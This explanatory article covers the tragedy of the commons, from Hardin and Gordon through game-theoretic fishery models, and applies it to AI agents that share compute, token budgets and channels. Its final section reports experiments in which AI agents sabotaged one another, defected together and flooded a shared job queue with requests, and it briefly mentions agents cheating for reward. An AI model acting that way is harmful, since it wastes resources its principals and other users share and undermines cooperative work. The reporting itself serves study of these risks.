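# The tragedy of the commons as a model for AI agents that compete over shared resources

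## Hardin's pasture and the idea of a shared resource

The tragedy of the commons is the claim that users who each act sensibly in their own interest will ruin a resource they share, such as a pasture, a fishing ground or the atmosphere. Garrett Hardin, a biologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gave the claim its name in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay in the journal *Science*. The idea is much older, and economists, political scientists and game theorists developed most of its precise vocabulary after Hardin's essay.

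In Hardin's story, a pasture is open to everyone, and each herder keeps as many cattle on it as he can. A herder who adds one more animal keeps all the proceeds when he sells it, so Hardin put the gain at nearly +1. The animal also eats grass that the other cattle need, but all the herders share this loss, and the owner bears only a fraction of −1. Because the sum is positive, he adds the animal. The same reasoning applies to the next animal and to every other herder, and the herds grow until the grazing fails. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, a history of the idea written for economists, call this probably the most quoted part of Hardin's essay.

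Suppose, in place of Hardin's +1 and −1, that an extra animal earns its owner $100 and does $150 of damage to the grazing, which the herders bear equally. With ten herders on the pasture, the owner bears $15 of the damage and comes out $85 ahead, while the other nine lose $15 each. If all ten add an animal, each earns $100 but bears a tenth of the $1,500 in damage, ending up $50 poorer than if everyone had held back. Hardin's own figures, taken literally, would leave the group about even, since +1 and −1 cancel. The tragedy occurs only if the total damage exceeds the gain, as one would expect on a crowded pasture. Economists call the $135 that falls on the other nine an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the one who acts.

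### What Hardin wanted the story for

Hardin's real subject was population growth, not cattle. He opened with the nuclear arms race, citing J. B. Wiesner and H. F. York's conclusion that the great powers would only make matters worse if they looked for a solution in science and technology alone. He put population growth in the same class of problems, those with no technical solution. He thought parents were in the same position as the herders because the welfare state spread the cost of a large family over everybody else.

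Hardin therefore wanted limits on births, and he attacked the principle, which he traced to the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, that families alone should decide how many children to have. He thought appeals to conscience would fail because people who restrained themselves would have fewer children than people who did not, and conscience would die out over the generations. He proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" instead. For pastures, fisheries and similar resources, he would accept either government regulation or private ownership, but for births, as Frischmann and colleagues point out, he considered only regulation.

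One can accept the herders' calculation and reject the population policy, and many later readers in effect did so. Frischmann and colleagues found that few economists engaged with the essay in its first ten years, and that those who cited it afterwards mostly used the phrase and left out the argument about births. Some of them thought Hardin had merely found an apt name for something economists already knew. But the name did matter. In *The Drama of the Commons*, a survey of the research that followed, Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues report that one large bibliography lists only 17 English-language academic works from before the essay with "commons", "common-pool resources" or "common property" in their titles. By 1984 the number had reached 115.

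The older of the two forerunners often cited in this literature is Aristotle, who wrote in *Politics* that what is common to the greatest number "has the least care bestowed upon it". He was arguing against the proposal in Plato's *Republic* that citizens should hold wives and children in common, and he worried that a man with a thousand sons would neglect all of them. He compared this to a household in which many attendants are often less useful than a few, because each leaves the work to the others. Aristotle was complaining about people who put in too little, whereas Hardin's herders take out too much, though the two failings often occur together.

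William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist, came much closer in a pair of lectures on population in 1833. Lloyd compared a man's own field with a common. If the field has just enough grass for his cattle, adding more gains him nothing, because they eat what the others would have eaten. On a common, the extra cattle take food from everyone's herds, and only a small part of it from his own. Hardin drew heavily on this comparison. But Lloyd also wrote that a common, like a field, has a "point of saturation", though a different one. Lloyd's herder eventually stops adding animals, though too late, while Hardin's adds them "without limit". Lloyd's version seems more careful, because an animal on a bare pasture is worth very little even to its owner.

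### Common-pool resources, stocks and flows

Economists now call Hardin's pasture a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard or expensive to keep users out and that whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Sea fish are the usual example, because a coast guard cannot easily watch a whole ocean and two boats cannot land the same cod.

If either property changes, so does the problem. A cod on a fishmonger's slab is a private good, because only one household can eat it and the fishmonger can easily withhold it from people who do not pay. Scientific knowledge is a public good, because it is hard to stop anyone from using a published law of physics, and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Public goods are prone to free riding, where people enjoy the good and leave others to pay for it, but no one can use them up. A radio broadcast that anyone can receive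 is also a public good, since another listener takes nothing from the rest, but the band of frequencies that carries it is a common-pool resource, since two stations on the same frequency drown each other out.

Neither property is permanent. Dietz and colleagues give the example of rangeland, which was very expensive to keep people off until barbed wire was invented. The properties can also differ between the benefits of a single resource. A forest's timber is gone once someone cuts it, but its protection against floods serves the whole valley. Users can also spoil a common-pool resource by adding things to it. When factories drain their waste into a river, they have the herders' problem in reverse, because each factory saves money by polluting water that everyone downstream shares.

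A resource that grows back has a stock, the amount that exists, and a flow, the amount it yields in each period. Suppose a lake holds 1,000 tonnes of fish and gains 100 tonnes a year. Boats that land 100 tonnes a year take only the flow and can continue indefinitely. If they land 150 tonnes, they also take 50 tonnes of the stock, and the lake begins the next year with 950. Fewer fish are then left to reproduce, so the next year's growth may well be smaller, and the same catch would then reduce the stock by more than 50 tonnes.

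Stocks recover at very different rates. Oil does not come back on any human timescale. Animals and plants take anywhere from less than a year to decades, and Dietz and colleagues note that those that recover slowly are harder to manage, because users may not notice overharvesting until recovery is already in danger. Radio bandwidth becomes useless when too many transmitters share it, but recovers as soon as enough of them stop.

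### Open access is not common property

Hardin's story begins, "Picture a pasture open to all." This describes open access, where anyone may use a resource and no rule limits how much they take. Under common property, by contrast, a definite group owns the resource, sets the terms for its members' use, and can turn outsiders away. A village whose families may each graze a fixed number of cows has common property. Hardin's calculation does not apply there without changes, because herders are not free to add cows as they wish.

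Frischmann and colleagues argue that Hardin misused the word "commons" in two ways. He applied it to the pasture itself, when it properly describes a way of governing a pasture, and he used it to mean open access. The criticism is fair, and Hardin later conceded part of it, remarking that he should have written about the *unmanaged* commons. The criticism also narrows his claim considerably, because the same grassland can be open to all or belong to a village, a rancher or the state, and his argument covers only the case where nothing restrains the users.

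The confusion persisted in Hardin's encyclopedia entry *Tragedy of the Commons*, which has the same title as the essay. The entry describes satellite photographs of northern Africa from 1974 that showed a dark patch of 390 square miles. On the ground, investigators found a fenced ranch with plenty of grass, surrounded by land that grazing had stripped. The owners had divided the ranch into five parts and moved their animals to a new part each year, which gave the grass four years to recover. Nobody owned the land outside, and nomads grazed it freely. The example compares private property with open access and leaves out well-run village pastures, so it cannot show that private ownership is the only cure. A group of herders might also adopt the same rotation.

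Many governments acted on the same mistake in the 1960s and 1970s, especially in developing countries. They took forests, pastures and inshore fisheries into state ownership, on the theory that a single owner would look after them. Dietz and colleagues describe the results as sometimes disastrous. The new laws made the existing local rules illegal, and the state often had too few trained people to put anything in their place. Common property legally became government property, but in practice it was often open access. In these places, the resource had been sustained by the kind of local arrangements that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent her career documenting.

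### The herders' choice as a game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains more precisely why the herders are stuck. The standard starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police hold two accomplices. If neither informs on the other, both get light sentences, and if both inform, both get long ones. If only one informs, he goes free or nearly so, and the other gets an even longer sentence. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

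Two herders who share one pasture face the same problem. Each extra animal still brings its owner $100 and does $150 of damage, but the damage is now split between two, so each animal costs each herder $75. The table shows what each herder gains or loses compared with leaving the herds as they are.

| | B holds back | B adds an animal |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: $0; B: $0 | A: −$75; B: +$25 |
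| **A adds an animal** | A: +$25; B: −$75 | A: −$50; B: −$50 |

In the table, if B holds back, A gains $25 by adding an animal and nothing by holding back. If B adds an animal, A loses $50 by adding one too and $75 by holding back. Adding is $25 better for A in both cases, so it is a dominant choice, meaning one that is best for a party whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so both add an animal and each loses $50, which neither would have lost if both had held back.

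That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. A herder who alone returned to his old herd size would lose $75 instead of $50, so neither does. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and here both herders would be better off if they both held back. But holding back together is not an equilibrium, because either herder could then gain $25 by enlarging his herd.

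Dominant choices always produce a Nash equilibrium, but a game can have equilibria without any dominant choice, and some researchers have argued that real commons are often like this. In an assurance game, each herder prefers to hold back if the other does too, and adds an animal only for fear that the other will. Both holding back and overgrazing together are therefore equilibria. The herders' problem is a lack of trust, which a credible promise could solve. The economist C. Ford Runge thought this game described many villages in developing countries better than the prisoner's dilemma did, because families there had lived side by side for generations and expected to continue.

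Experiments that Dietz and colleagues review support Hardin's prediction when people choose once and cannot communicate. The prediction does not reliably hold when people play the game repeatedly with no fixed end, or when they can talk. So the table is best read as describing one set of conditions, and anyone who applies it to a new kind of user has to check whether those conditions are present.

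### AI agents as herders

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal that someone gave it or that it has learned. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. For example, an agent might repair software overnight for a company by running the tests, reading the errors, changing the code and trying again. The herders' arithmetic applies to any user, human or not, that counts the whole of its own gain but only its own share of the damage. The computer scientist Roy Turner applied it to artificial agents as early as 1993.

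A compute budget is perhaps the most familiar resource that such agents share. Suppose a company gives fifty agents one monthly allowance of processor time. Every hour that one agent spends checking its work for the tenth time is an hour the other forty-nine cannot use. The company could easily cap each agent's use, so exclusion is easier here than at sea. But until somebody sets the caps, all fifty agents have open access to the allowance. Frischmann and colleagues list servers alongside pastures and highways as resources that users can congest or wear out.

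A wireless channel fits the definition more closely. Delivery robots that transmit on the same frequency at the same time interfere with one another, and it is hard to stop anyone with a radio from using the channel. A robot that repeats every message three times to make sure one gets through improves its own chances but makes other users' messages more likely to fail.

The third case is a depot with four charging points and twenty electric vans, each controlled by its own agent. A van that tops up at 80 per cent, just in case, occupies a charging point that a nearly empty van may need. If all twenty agents follow that policy, the queue never clears.

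These resources fail in different ways. The company's agents can use up the whole allowance by the twentieth of the month, leaving none until the first. The robots and the vans have no stock to run down. Overuse causes lost messages and waiting time, and both end soon after demand falls.

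## The formal model: why overuse pays and when it empties the resource

The herders' table covered two users, each making one decision, but the same arithmetic works for any number of users. In *Social Impact*, a section of their AI textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth imagine 100 people who each choose between driving and walking. Driving is worth 10 units to the driver and does 100 units of damage to the environment. All 100 people share that damage equally, so each loses 1 unit. Walking is worth 1 unit to the walker and does no damage.

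A driver therefore nets 9 from his own trip, and a walker nets 1. Other people's driving lowers both figures by the same amount, so driving is always 8 units better. That makes driving the dominant choice, so everyone drives. Each person then gains 10, bears 100 units of damage and ends at −90. If they had all walked, each would have ended at +1.

Each trip does 100 units of damage, 99 of which fall on other people. Poole and Mackworth point out that a tax of 99 on each trip would make people walk. Any tax above 8 would also make people walk here, but a tax of 99 makes the driver's payoff from the trip (10 − 1 − 99 = −90) equal to the whole group's (10 − 100 = −90).

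### Choosing how much to take

Most users of a shared resource decide how much to take, not just whether to take any. Suppose n crews share a fishing ground and fish a total of X days in a season. A day's catch sells for a − X dollars, because each day of fishing leaves fewer fish for the rest. Each day costs a crew c dollars in fuel and wages, so a crew that fishes x days makes a profit of x(a − X − c) dollars.

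One more day earns the crew about a − X − c, but it also takes a dollar off the value of each of the x days the crew already fishes. The crew stops adding days when the gain equals the loss, at x = a − X − c. All the crews face the same condition, so each fishes x days and X = nx. Solving for x gives (a − c)/(n + 1) days per crew, and total use at equilibrium is n(a − c)/(n + 1).

If the crews acted as one business, they would count the lost dollar on all X days. They would stop adding days when that total loss, X, equaled the profit from one more day, a − X − c, so the joint optimum is X = (a − c)/2. Their joint profit there is (a − c)²/4, compared with n(a − c)²/(n + 1)² at equilibrium. At equilibrium, the crews therefore earn a fraction 4n/(n + 1)² of the maximum joint profit. The table shows the results for a = $130 and c = $10.

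| Crews | Total days fished | Joint profit | Share of the best joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | $3,600 | 100% |
| 2 | 80 | $3,200 | 89% |
| 4 | 96 | $2,304 | 64% |
| 10 | 109 | $1,190 | 33% |

Two crews do not stay at a combined 60 days because each can earn more by adding a day. Suppose each fishes 30 days and makes a profit of $1,800. If one crew fishes a 31st day, its profit rises by $29 to $1,829, while the other's falls by $30 to $1,770. Their combined profit falls by only $1, but each further day reduces it by more than the last.

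In this version, overuse is an equilibrium but not a dominant choice. A crew's best number of days is half of what remains after subtracting the other crews' days from 120. If the others fish a total of 30 days, the crew's best reply is 45 days; if they fish 80, it is 20; and if they fish 120, it is to stay in port.

As a result, restraint by one crew gives the other a reason to work more. If one of the two crews cuts back on its own from 40 days to 30, the other does best to go from 40 to 45, which cancels half of the reduction. The first crew's profit falls from $1,600 to $1,350, while the other's rises to $2,025. In the driving example, by contrast, one person's decision to walk gives nobody else a reason to drive more.

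It also means that the crews stop at some point, like Lloyd's herder and unlike Hardin's. Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, recall that the economist Partha Dasgupta objected to Hardin's essay on similar grounds. Dasgupta thought it would be hard to find another passage as short and famous with so many errors. He argued that a herder may ignore what an extra animal costs other people, but still pays his own costs. If those rise fast enough as his herd grows, the number of cattle levels off before the pasture is ruined.

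### Gordon's fishery and free entry

As the number of crews grows, total use approaches a − c, which is 120 days in the example. At that point a day's catch is worth what it costs, leaving no profit. The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon reached this result for fisheries 14 years before Hardin's essay, but Hardin seems not to have connected it to his own argument.

Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, trace the idea to Gordon's 1951 survey on Prince Edward Island, where there were too many fishermen and they earned little. Lobster landings there had not risen for years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially.

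Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, explained overuse by how people decide to enter a fishery. A newcomer considers whether the average catch would cover his costs. He has no reason to consider how much his boat would add to the total. For example, if a day of fishing costs $10 and 60 days bring in $70 each, the total catch is worth $4,200. A 61st day would bring in $69, for a profit of $59, but would raise the total only to $4,209, because the boats already there would catch $60 less. The fleet as a whole would therefore spend $10 to gain $9.

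Boats therefore keep arriving until the average catch falls to $10. The fleet then spends $1,200 to land $1,200 worth of fish, using twice the effort of the best plan to catch less than a third as much. Economists call the lost surplus rent, and Gordon argued that most of what people called overexploitation reflected the fact that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent". He used the term "common property", but he was describing open access.

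Gordon used "overexploitation" to mean wasted effort, and his model did not predict an empty sea. In his equations, a larger fleet always lands more fish, though each extra boat adds less than the one before. Parent and colleagues show that he explained these diminishing returns by a general economic law in 1953 and attributed them to the shrinking fish population only in his 1954 article. Nothing in Gordon's model changes over time. The biologist Milner Schaefer put a growing population into the model in 1957, although many later accounts credit Gordon with combining economics and population biology.

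### Regrowth and the maximum sustainable yield

Schaefer used the logistic law, under which a stock S grows by rS(1 − S/K) per period. K is the capacity, the largest stock the environment can support, and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. Growth is small when there are few fish to breed or when the water is nearly full. It peaks at rK/4, when the stock is at half of capacity. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest amount that users can take every period without shrinking the stock.

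The lake in the previous section, with 1,000 tonnes of fish and growth of 100 tonnes a year, fits this law if its capacity is 2,000 tonnes and r is 0.2. Growth is then at its peak. With a stock of either 500 or 1,500 tonnes, growth would be only 75 tonnes a year.

Suppose the boats on this lake land 110 tonnes every year, 1.1 times the maximum sustainable yield. In the first year the stock falls by 10 tonnes. After twenty years about 770 tonnes remain, and the fishery may still look fairly healthy. But the decline speeds up as regrowth weakens, and the boats take the last fish in the forty-second year. A fixed catch above the maximum sustainable yield eventually removes all the fish, however large the starting stock.

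A smaller catch can also empty the lake if the stock is already low. With a fixed catch of 75 tonnes, a stock that starts above 500 tonnes moves towards 1,500 and stays there. A stock that starts below 500 tonnes grows by less than the boats take, so it shrinks to nothing.

A fixed number of fishing days works differently from a fixed catch, because a day brings in less as fish become scarce. Suppose each day catches a fraction q of the stock S, so that E days land qES. The stock is steady when catch equals growth, which happens at S = K(1 − qE/r). The long-run stock falls in a straight line as the number of days rises, and so does the value of a day's catch. That value has the same form as a − X in the example of the fishing crews, so the example can represent a logistic fishery in its steady state.

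Read this way, the example also shows how much of the stock is left. A day's catch is worth $130 when the stock is at capacity and would be worth nothing at 130 days, when no fish would remain. The best joint plan, 60 days, keeps the stock at 54 per cent of capacity. Two crews leave 38 per cent, four leave 26 per cent, ten leave 16 per cent and free entry leaves 8 per cent. The best plan keeps slightly more than half because each day of fishing costs money and yields more when there are more fish.

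Only the $10 cost keeps the last 8 per cent from being fished. If fishing cost nothing, n crews would leave 1/(n + 1) of capacity, and free entry would leave nothing. The total catch would also shrink towards zero as the number of crews grew. *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022) contains a similar result for a logistic fish population that spreads through space, with a Nash equilibrium in which the total harvest goes to zero as the number of players increases.

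But adding users does not always empty the resource. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) studies several "greedy" populations that share a resource with one population whose policies help to restore it. An authority for each greedy population sets its extraction rate. Exactly one equilibrium preserves the resource and has all the authorities choosing the same rate. The resource level at this equilibrium falls as greedy populations are added, but under some policies of the restoring population it stays above zero no matter how many are added.

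The same game has infinitely many equilibria in which the resource is gone. They arise when, for every authority, the others together extract more than the responsible population can restore. No authority can then save the resource by cutting its own extraction to zero, so none has a reason to extract less.

### The fish war

The fishing crews in the model choose one level of effort and keep it, but real users can fish hard now and ease off later. How they weigh one season against another depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a reward one period later counts compared with the same reward now. At a discount factor of 0.95, $100 next year counts as $95 today, and $100 in two years counts as about $90.

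Levhari and Mirman built this into a game in *The Great Fish War* (1980), written when countries often disputed fishing rights. In the game, two countries fish the same stock, and each considers how its own catch and its rival's will change the stock available next season.

The model measures the stock as a fraction of the size it would reach without fishing. If a fraction y is left after the season's catch, the next season begins with y^α, where α is a growth exponent between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a stock of one quarter grows to one half. Each country's payoff is the logarithm of its catch, so doubling a catch adds the same payoff whether the catch was large or small, and a catch of zero is infinitely bad.

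These assumptions make the game solvable by hand. If a country leaves 1 per cent more fish in the water, the next season's stock is about α per cent larger, the one after that about α² per cent larger, and so on. If every country takes a constant share of the stock, its later catches are larger by the same percentages. Leaving 1 per cent more fish is then worth αβ + (αβ)² + … = αβ/(1 − αβ) times as much as a 1 per cent larger catch today, where β is the discount factor.

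If αβ = 0.9, the sum is 9. Each country then keeps fishing until the remaining stock is nine times its own catch, because at that point one more tonne is worth as much to it left in the water as caught. If n countries all catch the same amount, the original stock equals n catches plus the remaining stock, which is the size of nine catches, so the share left is 9/(9 + n).

*Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) derives the share left for any number of users, n, as αβ/(n(1 − αβ) + αβ). The last column of the table shows where the stock settles if α = 10/11 and β = 0.99, so αβ = 0.9.

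| Users | Share of the stock left each season | Long-run stock, compared with no fishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.06% |

A group that maximised its members' joint payoff would leave the same 0.90 as a single user. Each country in the game leaves less, although it values the future just as highly as the group does, because its rivals will take part of whatever it saves. This makes a tonne left in the water worth less to the country than to the group.

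The stock never reaches zero, so Akao and Sorger call the outcome sustainable, though below the optimum. "Sustainable" seems too generous a word for the case with ten users, who together end up catching less than 1 per cent of what a single user would catch alone.

The fish war also assumes fast growth. Under y^α, a stock multiplies faster the smaller it gets, and with ten users the fish left after each harvest more than double by the next season. The stock in the logistic lake can never grow by more than 20 per cent a year, so it would die out if the boats left only 47 per cent of it each year. The positive equilibrium stock in the fish war is therefore weak evidence about resources that recover slowly.

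### Equilibria that spare the resource

Levhari and Mirman found one equilibrium of their game, in which every user takes a constant share, but there are others. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, characterised all the equilibria of such games in which users' choices depend only on the present stock and not on who took what before. They found that these equilibria need not involve overuse, and gave an example in which users take too little.

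When users respond to the size of the stock, they also respond indirectly to one another. Suppose everyone else fishes lightly while the stock is above a certain threshold and heavily once it falls below. A user who takes the stock below the threshold causes the others to fish heavily, so he has a selfish reason to keep it above. The threshold may even be higher than the stock that would be best for the group, in which case everyone leaves fish in the water that they would all be better off catching.

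Dutta and Sundaram also proved that the users' payoffs in these equilibria always fall short of the best the group could achieve. Self-interest without memory is therefore inefficient, but the reason may be that users catch too little.

Sorger (1998), in *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, found infinitely many equilibria in another standard model, provided the resource is productive enough. All of them eventually lead to overuse, though some keep the stock close to its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time. With enough players, taking as much as possible at every moment is also an equilibrium. The same game can therefore have one equilibrium in which users conserve the resource for a long time and another in which they extract it as fast as they can from the start, and the theory does not predict which one they will reach.

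Akao and Sorger went further and showed that almost any path of the stock, including a chaotic one, can be an equilibrium of some game of this kind. They start from the path and construct a game that fits it, and the users in that game may care directly about the size of the stock. The more sharply the path swings, the less patient the users may have to be. One of their chaotic examples has a discount factor of about 0.01, which means users value a reward next period at about 1% of the same reward now. The result refutes the claim that economic theory implies ruin, but it helps little in predicting what will happen to a particular fishery.

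### Patience

An impatient user can empty a resource even when it has no rivals. *Fishing as a Supergame* (Hannesson 1997) gives the condition for how much stock a single owner, or a group acting as one, should leave each year. If fishing costs nothing and the price of fish is constant, the owner leaves enough fish that one more tonne left in the water would grow into 1/β tonnes by next year, where β is the discount factor. For the logistic lake, this means a stock of about 740 tonnes when β is 0.95 and about 440 tonnes when β is 0.9.

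Below about 0.83, the owner does best to take everything at once. Even in an almost empty lake, a tonne left behind grows to at most 1.2 tonnes by next year, which he values less than a tonne now. Depletion is therefore not proof of a tragedy of the commons. Akao and Sorger cite a model by Dockner and Nishimura in which users exhaust the stock when they cooperate but keep some of it when they compete.

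Patience also matters when there are several users. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that share an energy reserve, which refills by a logistic law. The paper also calculates what four ideal users would do under the same physical rules if each cared only about its own electricity supply. These users sustain the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95 and deplete it only when the calculation gives less weight to later service.

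### Repetition and the last round

Users who remember past choices can punish whoever breaks an agreement. Suppose the two herders from the first section's table choose every season whether to add an animal. Each holds back as long as the other does, but if either adds an animal, both add one every season from then on. A herder who breaks the agreement gains $25 once, then loses $50 every season instead of losing nothing.

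A loss of $50 every season, starting next season, has a present value of 50β/(1 − β), which exceeds $25 whenever the discount factor β is above one third. Seabright (1993), in *Managing Local Commons*, states that cooperation can last in any game of this kind only if the one-off gain from defecting is smaller than the discounted value of the cooperation the defector loses.

The folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, generalises the point. When the same players meet repeatedly and are patient enough, almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the punishment would can be an equilibrium. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium they will reach. Adding an animal every season is still an equilibrium, and herders who expect it of each other have no reason to stop.

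More users make restraint harder to sustain. If two fishing crews share the 60 days equally, each makes $1,800. A crew that breaks the agreement gains $225 in one season and loses $200 in each later season, so the agreement holds if the discount factor is above 0.53. With ten crews, each fishes 6 days and makes $360. A crew that cheats by fishing 33 days makes $1,089 that season, about three times as much, but only $119 a season after the agreement collapses. The agreement among ten crews therefore holds only if the discount factor is above 0.75.

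A living stock raises the temptation further, since a cheat can strip it before anyone reacts. Hannesson analysed a logistic fishery in which the others discover a defection after one period and then fish the stock down every period until further fishing no longer pays. Cooperation among N identical users holds only if

N < [β/(1 − β)] × (π⁰ − π\*)/πᵈ,

where π⁰ is the group's profit per period when it cooperates, π\* its profit when it does not, and πᵈ the extra profit from stripping the stock once. The cheat keeps all of πᵈ but bears only one Nth of the group's later losses, so the temptation grows with N.

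Hannesson calculated how large a group of users with equal costs could be and still cooperate. When the stock was cheap to fish and grew by at most 20 per cent a year, the limit was 2 users at a discount factor of 0.9, 3 at 0.95 and 15 at 0.99. Raising the maximum growth rate to 50 per cent roughly doubled these limits, because users then lost more by ruining the stock. Much higher fishing costs also roughly doubled them, because users then gained less by stripping it.

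Hannesson thought cooperation had reasonable prospects when two or three coastal states share a fish stock inside their 200-mile zones. He was much more pessimistic about the high seas, where there was no limit on the number of possible users. Under open access, neither the agreement nor the threat behind it works, because the profits from restraint attract newcomers who never joined the agreement.

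Even in a fixed group, the threat has to be credible. Seabright notes that breaking off an agreement to limit extraction may damage the resource so badly that the punishers lose more than they lost from the original cheating. They would then prefer to overlook the offence, and a cheat who foresees this has little to fear. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, added threats to Levhari and Mirman's fish war and worked out when they lead to an efficient result. He also examined which threats would survive if the players could renegotiate after a defection. Users must also be able to see fairly reliably whether the others are keeping to the agreement, which is easier when they graze cows on a village pasture than when they fish with nets at sea.

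The agreement can fail if the herders know which season is the last. If it is the tenth, neither can be punished later for what he does in it, so both add an animal. Restraint in the ninth season will therefore not be rewarded in the tenth, so both add an animal in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier season, so both add an animal from the start.

Even users who cooperate perfectly harvest a living stock differently in the final season. In Hannesson's model, if fish left after that season have no value to anyone, the best joint plan is to fish until another fish would cost more to catch than it sells for. A single owner whose lease was about to expire would do the same.

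Seabright points out that even a small chance that some player really prefers to cooperate can be enough to prevent the unravelling. Other players then gain by acting as if they shared that preference, at least until the end is near. Cooperation can also survive if nobody knows which round will be the last. Each user then multiplies the discount factor by the chance of another season. Ten crews with a discount factor of 0.95, who need this product to be at least 0.75, can keep their agreement as long as the chance of another season stays above about 79 per cent.

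## What changes when the users are AI agents

Hardin's argument reached computer science through distributed AI, which built systems from many programs that each made their own decisions. In the workshop paper *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, Turner (1993) argued that these programs would face the herders' problem whenever they used a shared resource close to its capacity. He considered such a resource doomed, though part of it survives in many of the models in the previous section.

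Turner discussed three remedies. Programs can follow a convention, such as giving up the processor after one second. The designer can privatise the resource by giving each program its own portion. Or the programs can accept the agreed coercion that Hardin favoured, with penalties for taking too much. Conventions suit programs better than they suit herders, because a designer who writes all the programs can make them all comply.

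Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, argued that even programs built for a single overall goal can face social dilemmas. A computational ecosystem, as he used the term, is a large system whose agents choose at different times, using local information that may be uncertain or late. He focused on public goods, but late information can similarly lead agents to overspend a shared budget. Suppose ten agents on one project share 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that providers count to bill for language model use. Each agent sees an hour-old balance of 100 million and starts a job that needs 15 million, so together they commit 150 million. A live balance would have prevented this, but it would not prevent overgrazing in the tragedy of the commons, where herders overgraze even with perfect information.

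### When a deployment is a commons

Hardin's calculation applies to a group of agents if four conditions hold. As with any common-pool resource, one agent's use must leave less for the others, and it must be hard to keep agents out. The agents must have separate goals, so that each counts its own gain and ignores most of the loss to others. There must also be no binding agreement on how much each agent takes. In the table, the herders' answers would be yes for rival use, no for exclusion, yes for separate goals and no for a binding agreement.

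| Shared resource | Is use rival? | Does anything limit each agent's use? | Do the goals differ? | Is there a binding agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit on one API key | Yes | Only if the owner sets caps | Yes, if the agents serve different people | Only if software enforces quotas |
| Compute pool | Yes | Often, through a scheduler | Usually | Often, through the scheduler's rules |
| Codebase | Only for testing time, merging and edits to the same lines | Partly, as owners can refuse changes | Often | Partly, through rules for merging |
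| Group order or travel budget | Yes | Outsiders cannot spend it, but members can | Yes | Only once members fix their shares |

Of the resources that agents share, an API key without usage caps is most like Hardin's pasture. The key is a code that lets programs use a company's language model and charge it to one account. A compute pool with quotas is closer to common property. Codebases are a mixed case. Reading code doesn't use it up, but an agent that makes a hasty repair saves itself time and creates extra work for everyone who works on the code later, much as a factory that pollutes a river leaves the damage to people downstream.

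People's agents already share resources like these. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions computing clusters, queues of code changes waiting for approval, and a tool from the delivery company DoorDash that lets several people's agents fill one group cart. In a blog post about the same research, Paliskara and colleagues also mention workplace messaging channels on Slack where agents from several companies work alongside a whole team.

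Whether anyone can impose a limit depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations accept common rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Inside a single organisation, a commons is mostly an administrative problem that a manager can fix by setting quotas, but on the open internet there may be nobody with the power to set them.

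### How agents differ from herders

Unlike a herder, who decides for himself how much he wants, an agent gets its goal from its principal, who typically describes one task and does not mention the other users. This makes conflict more likely by default. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three agents had orders to rewrite the same program in three different languages. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another, although many runs ended in a truce. A principal can ease the problem with a single sentence, for example by telling the agent that the task can wait until Friday.

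The agent may also bear none of the loss. A herder who ruins the pasture goes hungry, but an agent that drains a token budget loses nothing, and its principal may lose nothing too if the task finished in time. Suppose each of the two fishing crews in the previous section launches a separate agent for every day of fishing, instead of choosing its own number of days, and rewards each agent only for that day's profit. No agent then counts the loss it causes on other days, so total use rises from 80 days to the 120 of free entry, where no profit is left. If the agents also ignore the cost of fishing because their principals pay it, total use reaches 130 days and no fish are left.

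*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) formalizes this problem as "competitive resource overreach." In its model, five agents that handle images, text, video, code and voice share one server. Each agent's benefit always rises with the amount of computing it requests, so none has a reason to ask for less, and together they can ask for more than the server can supply. A real agent with a finite task has some restraint, because it can stop when the task is done.

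Designers may make agents short-sighted on purpose. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that other researchers have proposed myopic optimisation, which restricts long-term strategies, as a safeguard against agents that obtain reward by cheating over many steps. If many such agents share a reserve, however, each gives too little weight to the shortages its use will cause later.

Many of the agents may also be copies of one model, and copies tend to make similar choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave a new branch of the code the same name. In another, agents played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and could talk to each other, but they settled on one strategy and all defected at once. In a third, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place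 30 times a second. In one run, the programs made 2.4 million requests, and 117 jobs were accepted.

Similarity could help in principle. If two herders were certain to make the same choice, they would either both hold back and get $0 each or both add an animal and lose $50 each, so they would hold back. But each would have to know that the other was a copy and reason from that. The agents that defected together apparently didn't do this, so for now similarity seems to make matters worse.

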